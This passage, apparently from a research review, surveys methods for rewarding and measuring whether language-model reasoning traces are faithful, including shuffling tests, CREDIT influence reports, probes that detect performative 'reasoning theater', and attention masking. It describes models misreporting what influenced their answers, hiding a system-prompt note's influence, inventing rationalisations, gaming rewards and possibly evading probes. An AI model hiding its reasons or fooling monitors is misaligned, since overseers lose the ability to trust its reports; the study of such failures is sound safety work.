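Xiao Yu and colleagues suggest that sycophancy increased and refusals decreased because the model relied more on its trace. If it writes down a hinted answer, or an answer to an impossible question, it is more likely to give that as its final answer. They think this may be an unavoidable result of rewarding dependence accurately. CIR training had similar effects, which fits that view. But outcome reward also increased sycophancy and reduced refusals, so dependence is unlikely to be the only cause.

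### When the order of the steps does not matter

A model can depend heavily on a trace without depending on the order of its lines. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three large models write reasoning traces, shuffled the lines, and made each model answer immediately from its own shuffled trace. The table shows accuracy before and after shuffling.

| Model | Competition mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Graduate-level science (%) |
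|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 → 78.0 | 55.9 → 46.3 | 58.1 → 55.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.3 → 90.9 | 50.3 → 43.4 | 71.2 → 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 → 89.7 | 63.5 → 61.0 | 78.8 → 78.8 |

Chen and colleagues summarise the loss from shuffling as less than half a point, which fits the mathematics results but not the programming ones. In mathematics, the models depended almost entirely on their traces. Without a trace, two got every question wrong and gpt-oss-120b got 4 per cent right. A reward based only on whether shuffling changed the answer would have missed nearly all of this dependence.

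CRoS is more sensitive than that because it measures probabilities, which can fall even when the answer stays the same. It was also tested on much smaller models. But the mathematics results show that a low score can mean the order of the steps is unimportant, even if the reasoning itself matters.

Shuffling has so little effect partly because the answer often appears in the trace. When Chen and colleagues hid every occurrence of the correct answer from gpt-oss-120b, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.3 to 73.3 per cent. Shuffling the lines as well reduced it only to 71.3 per cent. The model could usually work out the answer from the remaining numbers, whatever their order.

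This also complicates a test that Xiao Yu and colleagues present in favour of CRoS. They took a sentence that reveals the answer and inserted it at different points in a trace. Depending on the position, the early answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and the adding mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, while the CRoS score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12. However, the scores are on different scales, and the highest CRoS score was 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 1.5 times for adding mistakes. The CRoS scores were probably low throughout because shuffling left the revealing sentence in the trace.

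Some sound reasoning has no fixed order. For example, a trace can work out the costs of apples, pears and plums in any sequence before adding them up. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025), training on logic solutions with shuffled steps improved accuracy in most comparisons. But *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that models trained on shuffled traces imitated the style of individual steps but lost the logical connection between them. Order may therefore matter more when a model learns to write reasoning than when it reads an answer from it, and how much it matters depends on the problem.

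This matters in practice because CRoS ranks the correct rollouts even when shuffling barely affects any of them, giving the highest-ranked the full bonus and the lowest-ranked the full penalty. With only two shuffles per trace, small differences could be mostly noise. When every rollout is correct and properly formatted, the outcome and format rewards cancel out, and this ranking alone determines which traces GRPO reinforces.

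A policy might also make order matter artificially. It controls where the line breaks go, so it could split sentences across lines and make any shuffle hard to read. But CRoS may also protect self-correction. A trace in which the model tries 3, rejects it and settles on 5 becomes ambiguous when its lines are out of order, which would raise its score. There is no direct evidence for either possibility, although the CRoS-trained model kept exploring, with calculations in 74 per cent of its steps on the number puzzle.

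### Depending on a trace, whatever it contains

A policy can also come to depend on having some reasoning in front of it, regardless of what that reasoning contains. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found evidence of this in a task where an assistant follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice at only about 13 per cent of the decision points. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and this reward:

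reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Correct is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Dependence is 1 if shortening the trace changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. A right decision earns 1.3 if it depends on the removed part of the trace and 1 if it does not.

The dependence reward made no measurable difference. Macro-F1, the main score, which weights performance on speaking and on staying silent equally, was 0.536 before training and 0.520 after training on correct decisions alone. With the dependence reward, it was 0.549 when the test emptied the trace and 0.500 when the test cut it partway through. Mendi and Bent consider these differences too small to distinguish from variation between training runs. The reward was meant to increase dependence, but dependence did not rise either.

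With its reasoning mode switched off, untrained Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Mendi and Bent's explanation is that disrupting the model's reasoning pushes it back towards this behaviour. When they cut traces in half, 27.7 per cent of decisions changed, and when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3 per cent changed. Since the filler contained no reasoning about the conversation, many of the changes after a cut probably came from disrupting the usual format.

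The 12.6-point difference between the two rates is a better measure of how much the content matters, because it shows how much closer half of the real reasoning keeps the model to its original decision than filler does. The reward did not include this comparison, so a policy that correctly stayed silent could earn the bonus because cutting its trace made it speak, whatever the trace contained.

This explanation is plausible, but Mendi and Bent did not test it by training with a reward that used the filler comparison. GRPO may also have had little training signal, because in about 15 of every 16 groups the rollouts all received the same reward. A separate run with larger groups, more varied sampling and longer training reduced that share to about 3 in 16. Performance still levelled off at the same point, so a lack of training signal is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

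CRoS avoids part of this problem because a shuffled trace has the same length and words as the original, so a policy cannot raise its score just by depending on the presence of some text in the reasoning span. However, a model might become less certain of its answer because shuffled text is unusual, rather than because the steps are out of order.

Mendi and Bent trained three models with each reward, changing only the random seed. The table shows the difference between the filler and half-trace rates for each model. For the untrained model, the difference was 12.6 points.

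| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Correct decisions and dependence | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

The dependence reward appears to add 18 points if we compare only the second seeds, but to subtract almost 5 if we compare only the third. It gave more consistent results, but every trained model scored below the untrained one. Each of the six results was statistically significant on its own evaluation questions, which shows that a large test set cannot make up for a single training run. The same caution applies to the comparisons between CRoS and the other rewards.

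## Can a model be rewarded for reporting correctly what changed its answer?

Another way to get a training signal from the policy is to change the prompt instead of the trace. A program runs the policy on the same question with and without a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion, and records whether the answer changes. It then compares the result with what the policy wrote about the suggestion. The report is correct if it credits the suggestion when the suggestion changed the answer, and doesn't credit it otherwise.

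Counterfactual Simulation Training also compares answers to two versions of a question, but it needs an outside simulator to read the trace. If the policy has to report any influence in a fixed format, a program can check the report directly.

### Four possible outcomes

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions that each come with a user's suggestion. The suggestion changes 20 of the answers.

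| | Model credits the suggestion | Model writes "none" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion changed the answer | 15 (correct) | 5 (omissions) | 20 |
| Suggestion made no difference | 16 (false attributions) | 64 (correct) | 80 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates in the two rows:

balanced accuracy = (15 ÷ 20 + 64 ÷ 80) ÷ 2 = (0.75 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.775

A model that always writes "none" scores 0.5, as does one that always credits the suggestion or guesses at random.

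A reward of 1 for each correct report can instead favour always writing "none" when most answers are uninfluenced. The model in the table would earn 0.79 on average, while one that always wrote "none" would earn 0.80. Including enough influenced answers in the training data would remove this advantage.

### Correcting one line of the answer

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, used behavioural labels to correct what models write about their answers. Their method, CREDIT, uses supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward and has four steps:

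1. The policy receives a question with a suggested answer. It writes a trace, an answer and a final line that begins "RELIED ON" and names any information the answer depended on, or "none".
2. The policy answers the question four more times without the suggestion. If its original answer matches the suggestion and at most one of the four new answers does, the suggestion counts as influential. If at least three match, or the original answer differs from the suggestion, it counts as non-influential. The method discards cases in which the original answer matches and exactly two of the new ones do.
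3. A program replaces the final line with a correct one and keeps the trace and answer as they were.
4. The policy trains on the corrected outputs.

The suggested answers came from users, retrieved passages, search tools and other AI systems. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models and tested them on 105 trivia questions, each with a correct and a wrong user suggestion.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omissions (%) | False attributions (%) |
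|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100 → 14 | 1 → 14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19 → 6 | 21 → 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66 → 7 | 14 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56 → 19 | 19 → 12 |

The gain for Qwen3-14B is borderline on this small test, but its score also rose from 0.74 to 0.88 on 500 other questions. When Zhou and colleagues gave each training example the final line of another example chosen at random, Qwen3-8B's score stayed at 0.50. The improvement therefore came from the labels rather than from learning the format.

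On a larger set of 1,708 questions, the three Qwen-based models scored 0.79 to 0.81 after training. Eleven leading commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 with the same instruction. GPT-5.5 scored highest of these, crediting the suggestion in 55 per cent of influenced cases and 23 per cent of uninfluenced ones. Claude Opus 5.5 credited it in only 10 per cent of influenced cases. The comparison favours CREDIT because the commercial models had no training on this task.

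Training a model to admit influence in its trace did not make its final line more accurate. Zhou and colleagues tested a simplified form of verbalization fine-tuning that inserted a standard admission into the traces of influenced answers. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 for admissions in the trace but stayed at 0.50 for the final line. The result was the same when they excluded the final line from the training loss to avoid teaching the model to write "none".

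Training on the final line alone also failed, because the model left out its answer in 109 of 120 responses. Training on the answer and the final line together worked slightly better than training on the whole output.

### More than checking for agreement

A simple rule could credit the suggestion whenever the answer matches it. For the two Qwen3 models, this rule scored 0.97 to 0.99 on wrong suggestions, because models rarely arrive at the same wrong answer independently. It scored only 0.53 to 0.58 on correct suggestions, because the models could often answer correctly without them. CREDIT scored 0.72 to 0.83 on correct suggestions, so it learned to do more than check whether the answer matched the suggestion.

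The most common reason Qwen3-8B makes a false attribution is still that it mistakes agreeing with a suggestion for being influenced by it. For example, when asked how many houses there are in Monopoly, it answered 32 in all four runs without a suggestion. When the user suggested 32, its final line credited the user and added "I would not have given this answer without it". Zhou and colleagues examined 50 false attributions and found that 48 were for answers the model would have given anyway.

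When the model didn't report that a suggestion had changed its answer, it usually presented the suggested answer as its own knowledge. For example, in all four runs without a suggestion, the model said Patrick Duffy played Bobby Ewing in *Dallas*. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer but wrote "none" for what had changed its answer.

The model may learn to report accurately without learning to examine its own computation. A separate classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer could partly predict which suggestions would be influential. It ranked an influential case above a non-influential one 78 per cent of the time, and 87 per cent when it also had the model's report. The reports add information, but much of what they convey may come from recognising which questions are hard. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim that the reports are accurate, but do not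 claim that the model introspects.

### Sources the training did not cover

CREDIT also improved reports about some unfamiliar sources of information. The table gives balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B on the trivia test.

| Source of the suggested answer | In full training? | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Search tool | Yes | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
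| Another AI system | Yes | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata | No | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User claiming expertise | No | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| System prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training a model to report one source of influence can make its reports about other sources less accurate. After training on user suggestions alone, the model usually credited either the user or nothing, even when a search result had changed its answer.

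The transfer also depends on wording. With a different metadata format, the gain shrank from 0.24 to 0.04, partly because the untrained model did better on that format. On longer passages arguing for wrong answers to science questions, taken from another benchmark, balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 across three training runs.

Even after training, the model rarely reported the influence of the system prompt, which contains a developer's instructions. When Zhou and colleagues added a note there stating a wrong answer, the model answered correctly 1 per cent of the time. Across notes stating correct and wrong answers, it credited the note in 2 per cent of the cases where the note influenced its answer. A developer's hidden instruction could therefore determine the answer while the model told the user that nothing had influenced it.

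### Turning a correlation into a reward

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to mention information that influenced their answers. The models chose an option before explaining it, so the method trains explanations of answers rather than the reasoning that leads to them.

They based the reward on a measure called Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between influence and mention across a dataset. Influence is 1 if the added information changed the answer and 0 otherwise. Mention is 1 if the explanation contains that information and 0 otherwise. If we treat crediting a suggestion as a mention, the invented table above gives:

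Phi-CCT = (15 × 64 − 5 × 16) ÷ √(20 × 80 × 31 × 69) = 0.48

The square root contains the row and column totals. A score of 1 means mention always matches influence, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Correlation can't be computed from a single explanation, so each explanation instead earns a reward of 1 if it mentions a factor that influenced the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Cheah and colleagues balanced the training cases so that the factor influenced the answer in half of them. A model that never mentioned the factor would therefore earn only 0.5 on average.

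The policy writes 16 explanations for each answer, and GRPO trains only on the explanation text.

Cheah and colleagues tested two kinds of added information. One was an opinion, such as a teacher's or friend's, that favoured a wrong option, and the other was a single word, such as "smilingly". They trained separate models on each kind, using questions about sentence meaning and social situations. The held-out questions came from two other datasets, on common sense and on combining facts.

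| Model and added information | Phi-CCT on familiar datasets | Phi-CCT on held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, inserted words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |

The best held-out score, 0.691, would mean that about 85 per cent of reports were correct if influenced and uninfluenced cases were equally common and the model erred equally often on both. But that score comes from one model and from opinions written with familiar templates. Training on inserted words barely carried over to new datasets.

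It is also unclear whether learning transferred from one kind of information to the other, because the paper's text and results table don't match. In the text, Cheah and colleagues report a score of 0.178 for Llama trained on inserted words and tested on opinions. In the table, that combination scored 0.057, and 0.178 is the score for training on opinions and testing on inserted words.

### Mentioning a word without explaining its effect

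Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways of gaming the reward. A policy could copy large parts of the prompt to make sure it mentioned the right word, so they measured the share of each explanation's words that also appeared in the prompt. That share did not increase significantly for explanations that correctly mentioned an influence. A policy could also avoid false mentions by writing less, and explanations did get shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations may improve the score while giving the reader less information.

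One of their examples shows a problem that neither check would catch. The question was what Remy would want to do after cutting to the chase while giving directions. Llama first chose giving directions in an organised fashion. When the program inserted "tutorially" before "organized", Llama switched to making sure the directions were accurate. After training, its explanation was that Remy would not worry about making the directions accurate or organised in "a tutorially fashion".

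That explanation earned the full reward because it contained "tutorially", even though it contradicts the chosen answer and does not say that the word caused the switch. A fixed statement of reliance, like CREDIT's final line, avoids this ambiguity. Word matching can also miss a correct explanation that paraphrases the added information.

### Where these methods still use other models

Neither method needs another model to judge whether the reasoning is faithful, but both use one elsewhere.

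| Task | CREDIT | Cheah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Create the altered prompts | Templates | Templates for opinions; a program inserts words and an unnamed language model ranks the results by how natural they sound |
| Decide whether the answer changed | Gemini 3.8 Flash compares free-text answers | A program compares the chosen options |
| Read the report during training | Not needed, because the label determines the correct line | A program searches for the added information |
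| Read the report during evaluation | Gemini 3.8 Flash | A program searches for the added information |

CREDIT therefore depends on Gemini for its training labels. Gemini only has to recognise, for example, that two differently worded answers name the same person. Its labels for the Qwen3 models' test outputs agreed with those from exact text matching 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Multiple-choice questions would remove the need for Gemini.

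### The argument for training on self-consistency

*Position* makes a general case for training on comparisons like these. Ordinary training scores each output separately, so it can miss failures that appear only when someone compares several outputs. An answer that flatters a user may look reasonable until the same model gives a different answer to someone with the opposite opinion. The proposal is to add a score for such comparisons:

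objective = ordinary training objective + λ × average consistency score

The consistency score could be 0 when the outputs fit together and −1 when they conflict, and λ sets its weight. The main argument for scoring consistency is that specifying how two answers should relate is often easier than specifying the correct answer to each. For example, a program can check whether the model's report about a suggestion matches its behaviour without knowing the answer to the question.

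One objection is that somebody still has to choose which relations matter and how to check them. The proposal allows language models to judge consistency, so this training can still depend on an outside grader. CREDIT and the reward used by Cheah and colleagues come closer to removing the grader because they compare only whether an answer changed and whether a report credits or mentions the cause.

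A model can also be consistent without being useful, for example by giving cautious answers that never conflict. The authors propose training for helpfulness at the same time, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour. They acknowledge that a consistent model could be consistently deceptive, and that strong pressure for consistency might encourage it to form a stable model of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested. They still expect models that describe their own behaviour reliably to be easier to oversee. That seems plausible for behaviour covered by the comparisons, but consistency there gives little assurance about other behaviour.

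### Changing the behaviour to fit the report

A mismatch between a report and an answer can be removed by changing either one. Suppose a policy answers B because of a professor's opinion, but reports "none" as the influence on its answer. It could start reporting the professor's opinion, or it could keep reporting "none" and stop following the professor. *Position* uses the term "self-description" for training that changes the report, and "self-alignment" for training that changes the behavior to match the report. Both outcomes are consistent, so a reward for consistency alone does not determine which one the policy learns.

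Learning to ignore an irrelevant opinion may be an improvement, but it does not teach the policy to admit when an opinion has influenced it. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they tried GRPO with a reward like the one used by Cheah and colleagues. About 79 per cent of rollouts were uninfluenced, so writing "none" every time would have earned most of the reward. On the test questions, the policy acknowledged only 2 per cent of the suggestions that influenced it, and its balanced accuracy was 0.51.

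Accuracy rose during training even though the reward did not depend on it. The policy may have learned to ignore wrong suggestions, but accuracy could have risen for other reasons.

Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about the original method because their version left out important parts of it. They did not balance the data, and they trained on the whole output. Cheah and colleagues trained only on explanations of an answer already given, which removes the direct reward for choosing a different answer. Answers can still change, since the same weights produce answers and explanations.

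### Labels that change or mislead

Cheah and colleagues took their labels from the model before training. They warn that these labels may have become outdated, and say they did not measure how far the model's decisions drifted.

The paper also describes its evaluation in two incompatible ways. In one passage, the score compares explanations with the trained model's current decisions, but in another it compares them with decisions collected before training. This affects what the 0.691 result means, because an explanation that matches the model's behaviour before training may be wrong about its behaviour afterwards.

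Zhou and colleagues also labelled their training data before training, but for testing they recomputed the labels from each trained model. Wrong suggestions overturned 51 per cent of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's otherwise correct answers before training and 40 per cent afterwards, a change the old labels would have missed.

Sampling noise can also look like influence. Suppose a policy answers B 60 per cent of the time whether or not a professor recommends it. If the policy answers B with the recommendation, a single run without the recommendation will give a different answer 40 per cent of the time, wrongly suggesting that the professor mattered. With CREDIT's four runs, the label is wrong 18 per cent of the time and the case is discarded 35 per cent of the time.

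Most answers in the trivia experiments were more stable than this. Zhou and colleagues estimated that repeating the four runs would leave 97 to 98 per cent of labels unchanged. Training with one run instead of four lowered balanced accuracy only from 0.86 to 0.83. Cheah and colleagues avoided random sampling by always taking the model's most likely answer when they built their dataset. However, if two options are almost tied, adding nearly any word could change which one is most likely.

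Even a stable label can miss a real influence. If a user and a search result both suggest B, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged because the other is enough. Testing them one at a time would then label both as having no influence, even if the model would have answered C without either.

### A correct report does not make the trace faithful

CREDIT keeps the original trace in its training examples, so it doesn't train the trace to agree with the corrected line. The trace often contains a draft of that line. Among responses with a draft, the share whose final line contradicted it rose from 2 per cent before training to 26 per cent after.

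Sometimes a model drafted a correct report in its trace but then gave a wrong one in its final line. One question asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated. The correct answer is Leon Trotsky, but the metadata gave Fidel Castro, and Qwen3-8B answered Castro. In its trace, the model planned to credit the metadata, but its final line read "none". The metadata's influence was therefore visible in the trace but not from the answer and report alone.

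## Can attention and activations replace a grader's reading?

Reading a reasoning trace doesn't show a grader when the model reached its answer or which parts of the text the answer drew on. The model's activations and attention contain evidence about both. Activations are the numbers each layer computes for every token, and attention sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. A program can record or alter activations and attention.

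*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information that a model's activations contain from the information the model relies on. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without using it to score the application. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from activations, can detect that the model represents gender, but not whether the score depends on it.

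### When a model settles on its answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from unfinished traces. They also had Gemini-2.5-Flash read the same traces and judge whether the model had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, the probes predicted the answer accurately from the start, well before Gemini could find it in the text. The gap was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and for DeepSeek-R1 the probe and Gemini improved at almost the same rate.

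For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90 per cent confidence before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence after which a model's answer stops changing. They cut traces after each sentence and made the model answer, as in the early answering test. The model's confidence usually rose in one large jump. Gemma-4-26B reached that point after 13 to 23 per cent of its trace, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent.

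Scalena and colleagues then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the jump, 61 per cent of answers stayed the same, compared with 95 per cent when they changed the same share after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. The later text clearly matters less, but they go too far in describing its influence as little or none. Changing half of the later numbers changed 28 per cent of answers, even though the earlier reasoning was intact.

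### ProFIL: withholding reward from padded traces

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, turned this kind of measurement into a training signal. Their method, ProFIL, tries to stop a policy from writing more reasoning once it could already give the correct answer. It has three stages:

1. A program cuts the base model's traces after each step and tells the model to stop and answer. The first step that yields the correct answer is the commitment point, and every later step counts as performative. If a ten-step trace first yields the correct answer after step 4, steps 5 to 10 are performative.
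2. A probe learns to recognise performative steps from the base model's activations at two layers. Neither the probe nor this copy of the model changes afterwards.
3. During GRPO, the policy writes a rollout and the frozen copy reads it. If the probe's average score is at or above a threshold, the rollout's reward and advantage both become 0.

Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, and one of those two is padded. Ordinary GRPO gives both correct rollouts an advantage of 1. ProFIL sets the padded rollout's reward to 0, which raises the other correct rollout's advantage to 1.73. The padded rollout's advantage would then be −0.58, but the filter sets it to 0, so training stops reinforcing that rollout without pushing the policy away from it. A wrong rollout with a high probe score also gets an advantage of 0 instead of the usual negative one.

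This reward uses no outside model, although the program needs the correct answers to label the steps. The probe design comes from *Features as Rewards* (2026), which rewarded a model for correcting unsupported claims. Parekh and Goyal say their use of a frozen copy differs from that work, but *Features as Rewards* also read the base model's activations during training.

Reading a rollout with the frozen copy is fairly fast. It took about 319 milliseconds for a programming problem, while a comparable policy update took 533.

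### How much padding ProFIL removes

Parekh and Goyal trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The table compares ordinary GRPO with ProFIL. "Flagged" is the share of traces that the probe scored at 0.9 or higher, except for tool use, where it is the average share of a trace's planning blocks.

| Domain | Policy | Flagged (%) | Accuracy (%) | Trace length with ProFIL |
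|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-8B | 0.6 → 0.0 | 77.8 → 83.0 | 19% shorter |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Llama-8B | 26.7 → 7.6 | 21.4 → 18.3 | 4% shorter |
| Tool use | Qwen-7B | 52.7 → 46.8 | 52.9 → 55.9 | 18% shorter |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Redux) | Qwen-7B | 1.6 → 0.8 | 62.4 → 62.4 | 5% longer |

The reported reductions range from 11 to 100 per cent, but this range is a poor guide to how well the method works. The 100 per cent reduction is a fall from three flagged traces in 500 to none, and the 50 per cent reduction on MMLU-Redux is a fall from eight to four. The tool-use test had only 68 traces, and its confidence intervals overlap. Only the programming result, a fall from about 35 flagged traces in 131 to 10, is clearly larger than sampling error. Even that result depends on using a cut-off of 0.9. At 0.05, the flagged share fell only from 48.9 to 40.5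 per cent.

Programming is also the domain where accuracy is least certain. The paper's main results show a rise from 30 to 37 per cent in the best score reached during training. At the end of training, however, ProFIL solved about four fewer problems than ordinary GRPO. Each method had only one training run per domain, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

A reward that penalised only length did not have the same effect. On the programming problems, it produced the shortest traces but raised the flagged share to 37.4 per cent, so ProFIL's probe evidently detects something other than length.

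Parekh and Goyal used the same probe in training and in measuring the result, so they also used judges that did not see its scores. GPT-4.1 rated 49 per cent of the programming traces as faithful after ordinary GRPO and 73 per cent after ProFIL. In a second test, a judge picked which of two traces had more padding for its length. It picked the ordinary GRPO trace in 71 per cent of mathematics pairs, 72 per cent of tool-use pairs, 58 per cent of exam pairs and 57 per cent of programming pairs.

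The probe and the judge both show improvement, but they differ on where it is largest. In mathematics, the probe flagged almost nothing before or after training, yet the judge's comparisons showed a clear difference. Flagged traces fell most in programming, where the judge's preference was close to even.

The policy could also have learned to evade the probe. To check, Parekh and Goyal labelled new programming traces by forcing answers again. The original probe ranked every performative example above every faithful one, both before and after training. This is reassuring, but oddly better than the probe's 93 per cent on held-out examples from the base model. A new probe trained on the updated policy flagged similar shares to the original probe, 29.0 per cent for ordinary GRPO and 6.9 per cent for ProFIL.

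In a test of changing activations while the model runs, the flagged share was a puzzling 8.0 per cent with the changes switched off, close to ProFIL's 7.6 per cent. If the 8.0 per cent comes from the untrained model, ordinary GRPO increased the padding and ProFIL mostly prevented the increase.

### Checking an answer is not always theatre

ProFIL treats everything after the first correct forced answer as performative, even if the answer later changes. Suppose a model's forced answer is correct after step 3, wrong at step 5 and correct again at step 8. Steps 4 to 8 would all count as performative, although the answer was still changing. On a question with four options, a lucky guess at the first step would make every later step count as performative. Scalena and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires the model to be confident and measures agreement with its own final answer.

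Parekh and Goyal's definition protects self-corrections that lead to the first correct answer because, as they argue, any mistake before the commitment point stays in the trace. But it doesn't protect checks that find nothing wrong with a correct answer. Those checks are also useful, since the model could not know in advance that its answer would pass.

Boppana and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself while predicting the output of some Python code. The probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2, but the model then identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed its answer. ProFIL would keep this correction because the earlier answer was wrong, but would have counted the same check as theatre if the earlier answer had been right.

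Their wider results suggest that much of this checking is genuine. In traces where the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout, 2.0 per cent of steps contained reconsideration, backtracking or a reported sudden realisation, compared with 4.5 per cent in other traces. But these steps did not consistently occur near changes in the probe's confidence. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered more often after such a change on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the order appeared to reverse.

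Scalena and colleagues caution that forcing an answer may also distort the measurement by pushing the model to commit when it would have kept deliberating. Later steps may help the model judge its confidence or answer follow-up questions, and a test of the final answer would miss these uses.

ProFIL's label also misses cases where a model settles early on a wrong answer. If the model adopts a professor's mistaken opinion and invents a justification for it in the trace, no step yields the correct answer, so the trace gets a performative score of zero. The outcome reward penalises the wrong answer, but the label doesn't identify the rationalisation.

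### A probe can read what the model does not use

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether the information a probe detects can affect the model's answer. They gave five small chat models yes-or-no questions and trained probes on the activations just before the reasoning began. On questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, the probes ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case at least 98 per cent of the time. On logic questions, where reasoning usually helped more, the figure was 69 to 88 per cent.

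Cox and colleagues then shifted the model's activations as it wrote, in the direction that the probe associated with "yes" or "no". This changed more answers than equally large shifts in unrelated directions. In one case, a model pushed towards "yes" justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but it does not show that the answer was fixed in advance. Because the shifts continued throughout the reasoning, they show only that this direction can influence the answer, not that the model normally relies on its state before the trace. In another test, Cox and colleagues replaced correct reasoning with misleading reasoning. On the anachronism questions, this changed more than half of each model's answers, even though the probes had been almost perfect. A model can therefore have a likely answer before it starts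 writing and still depend on the trace.

### AtManRL: finding the tokens an answer needs

Changing a model's attention and measuring the effect on its answer is a better test of which earlier tokens the answer uses than reading the attention weights. A token with a large weight may have little influence, either because it carries little information that affects the answer or because the same information is available elsewhere.

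Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, do this with a mask, a set of numbers added to the model's attention scores:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d + mask)

Q and K are the query and key vectors that the model compares to score how relevant one token is to another, and d is the size of each vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A negative mask value reduces attention to a token, and a value of 0 leaves it unchanged.

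The mask starts at −0.4 for every token in the trace, and a scaling factor makes this −4 in the attention calculation. This suppresses the whole trace. A program then adjusts only the mask for 200 steps to make the answer likely again. Tokens that the answer needs should return towards 0, while unnecessary tokens should remain suppressed. Höth and colleagues call a token's measurable contribution to the answer its saliency, and add the trace's average saliency to the outcome reward:

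reward = outcome reward + saliency

The outcome reward is 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Because saliency is an average, filler should lower it.

The published formula does not match this description. It divides each final mask value by −0.4 and averages the results. A fully restored token contributes 0 and a suppressed one contributes 1, so the formula gives the highest reward when the answer depends on none of the trace. This may only be a mistake in the paper, such as a missing subtraction, but anyone reproducing the method would need to check the code.

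Höth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and compared it with the same model trained on outcome reward alone. They tested each on 1,000 questions per dataset and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct.

| Test | Trace length (tokens) | Solved in four attempts (%) | Numbers (% of tokens) | Common function words (% of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 186.6 → 104.4 | 90.0 → 89.6 | 11.4 → 16.8 | 28.8 → 21.6 |
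| MMLU | 240.0 → 129.5 | 78.5 → 78.6 | 2.4 → 2.9 | 38.5 → 37.5 |

The traces shrank to almost half their length with little change in the number of questions solved. However, scoring only the best of four attempts can hide a loss of reliability, and there was no comparison with a simple length penalty. Shorter traces are also weak evidence of greater dependence, because training on CIR shortened traces too but made them less informative.

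Höth and colleagues did not test whether the traces became more faithful. They describe saliency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also warn that the reward may discourage self-correction, because phrases such as "wait, let me rethink" may contribute little to the final answer.

Saliency is also limited because the activations at a token contain information from earlier text as well as from the token itself. In the loan experiment, for example, a sentence about expenses could receive a high saliency score because its activations contain information about nationality, even if the sentence doesn't mention nationality.

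### Controlling the route from question to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* changes how the policy learns from its reward and leaves the reward alone. The aim is to make the policy learn to pass information from the prompt through the trace. The paper tests four changes to the GRPO update:

| Method | What changes during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens cannot attend to the prompt |
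| Gradient mask | Answer tokens can attend to the prompt, but training does not reinforce that connection |
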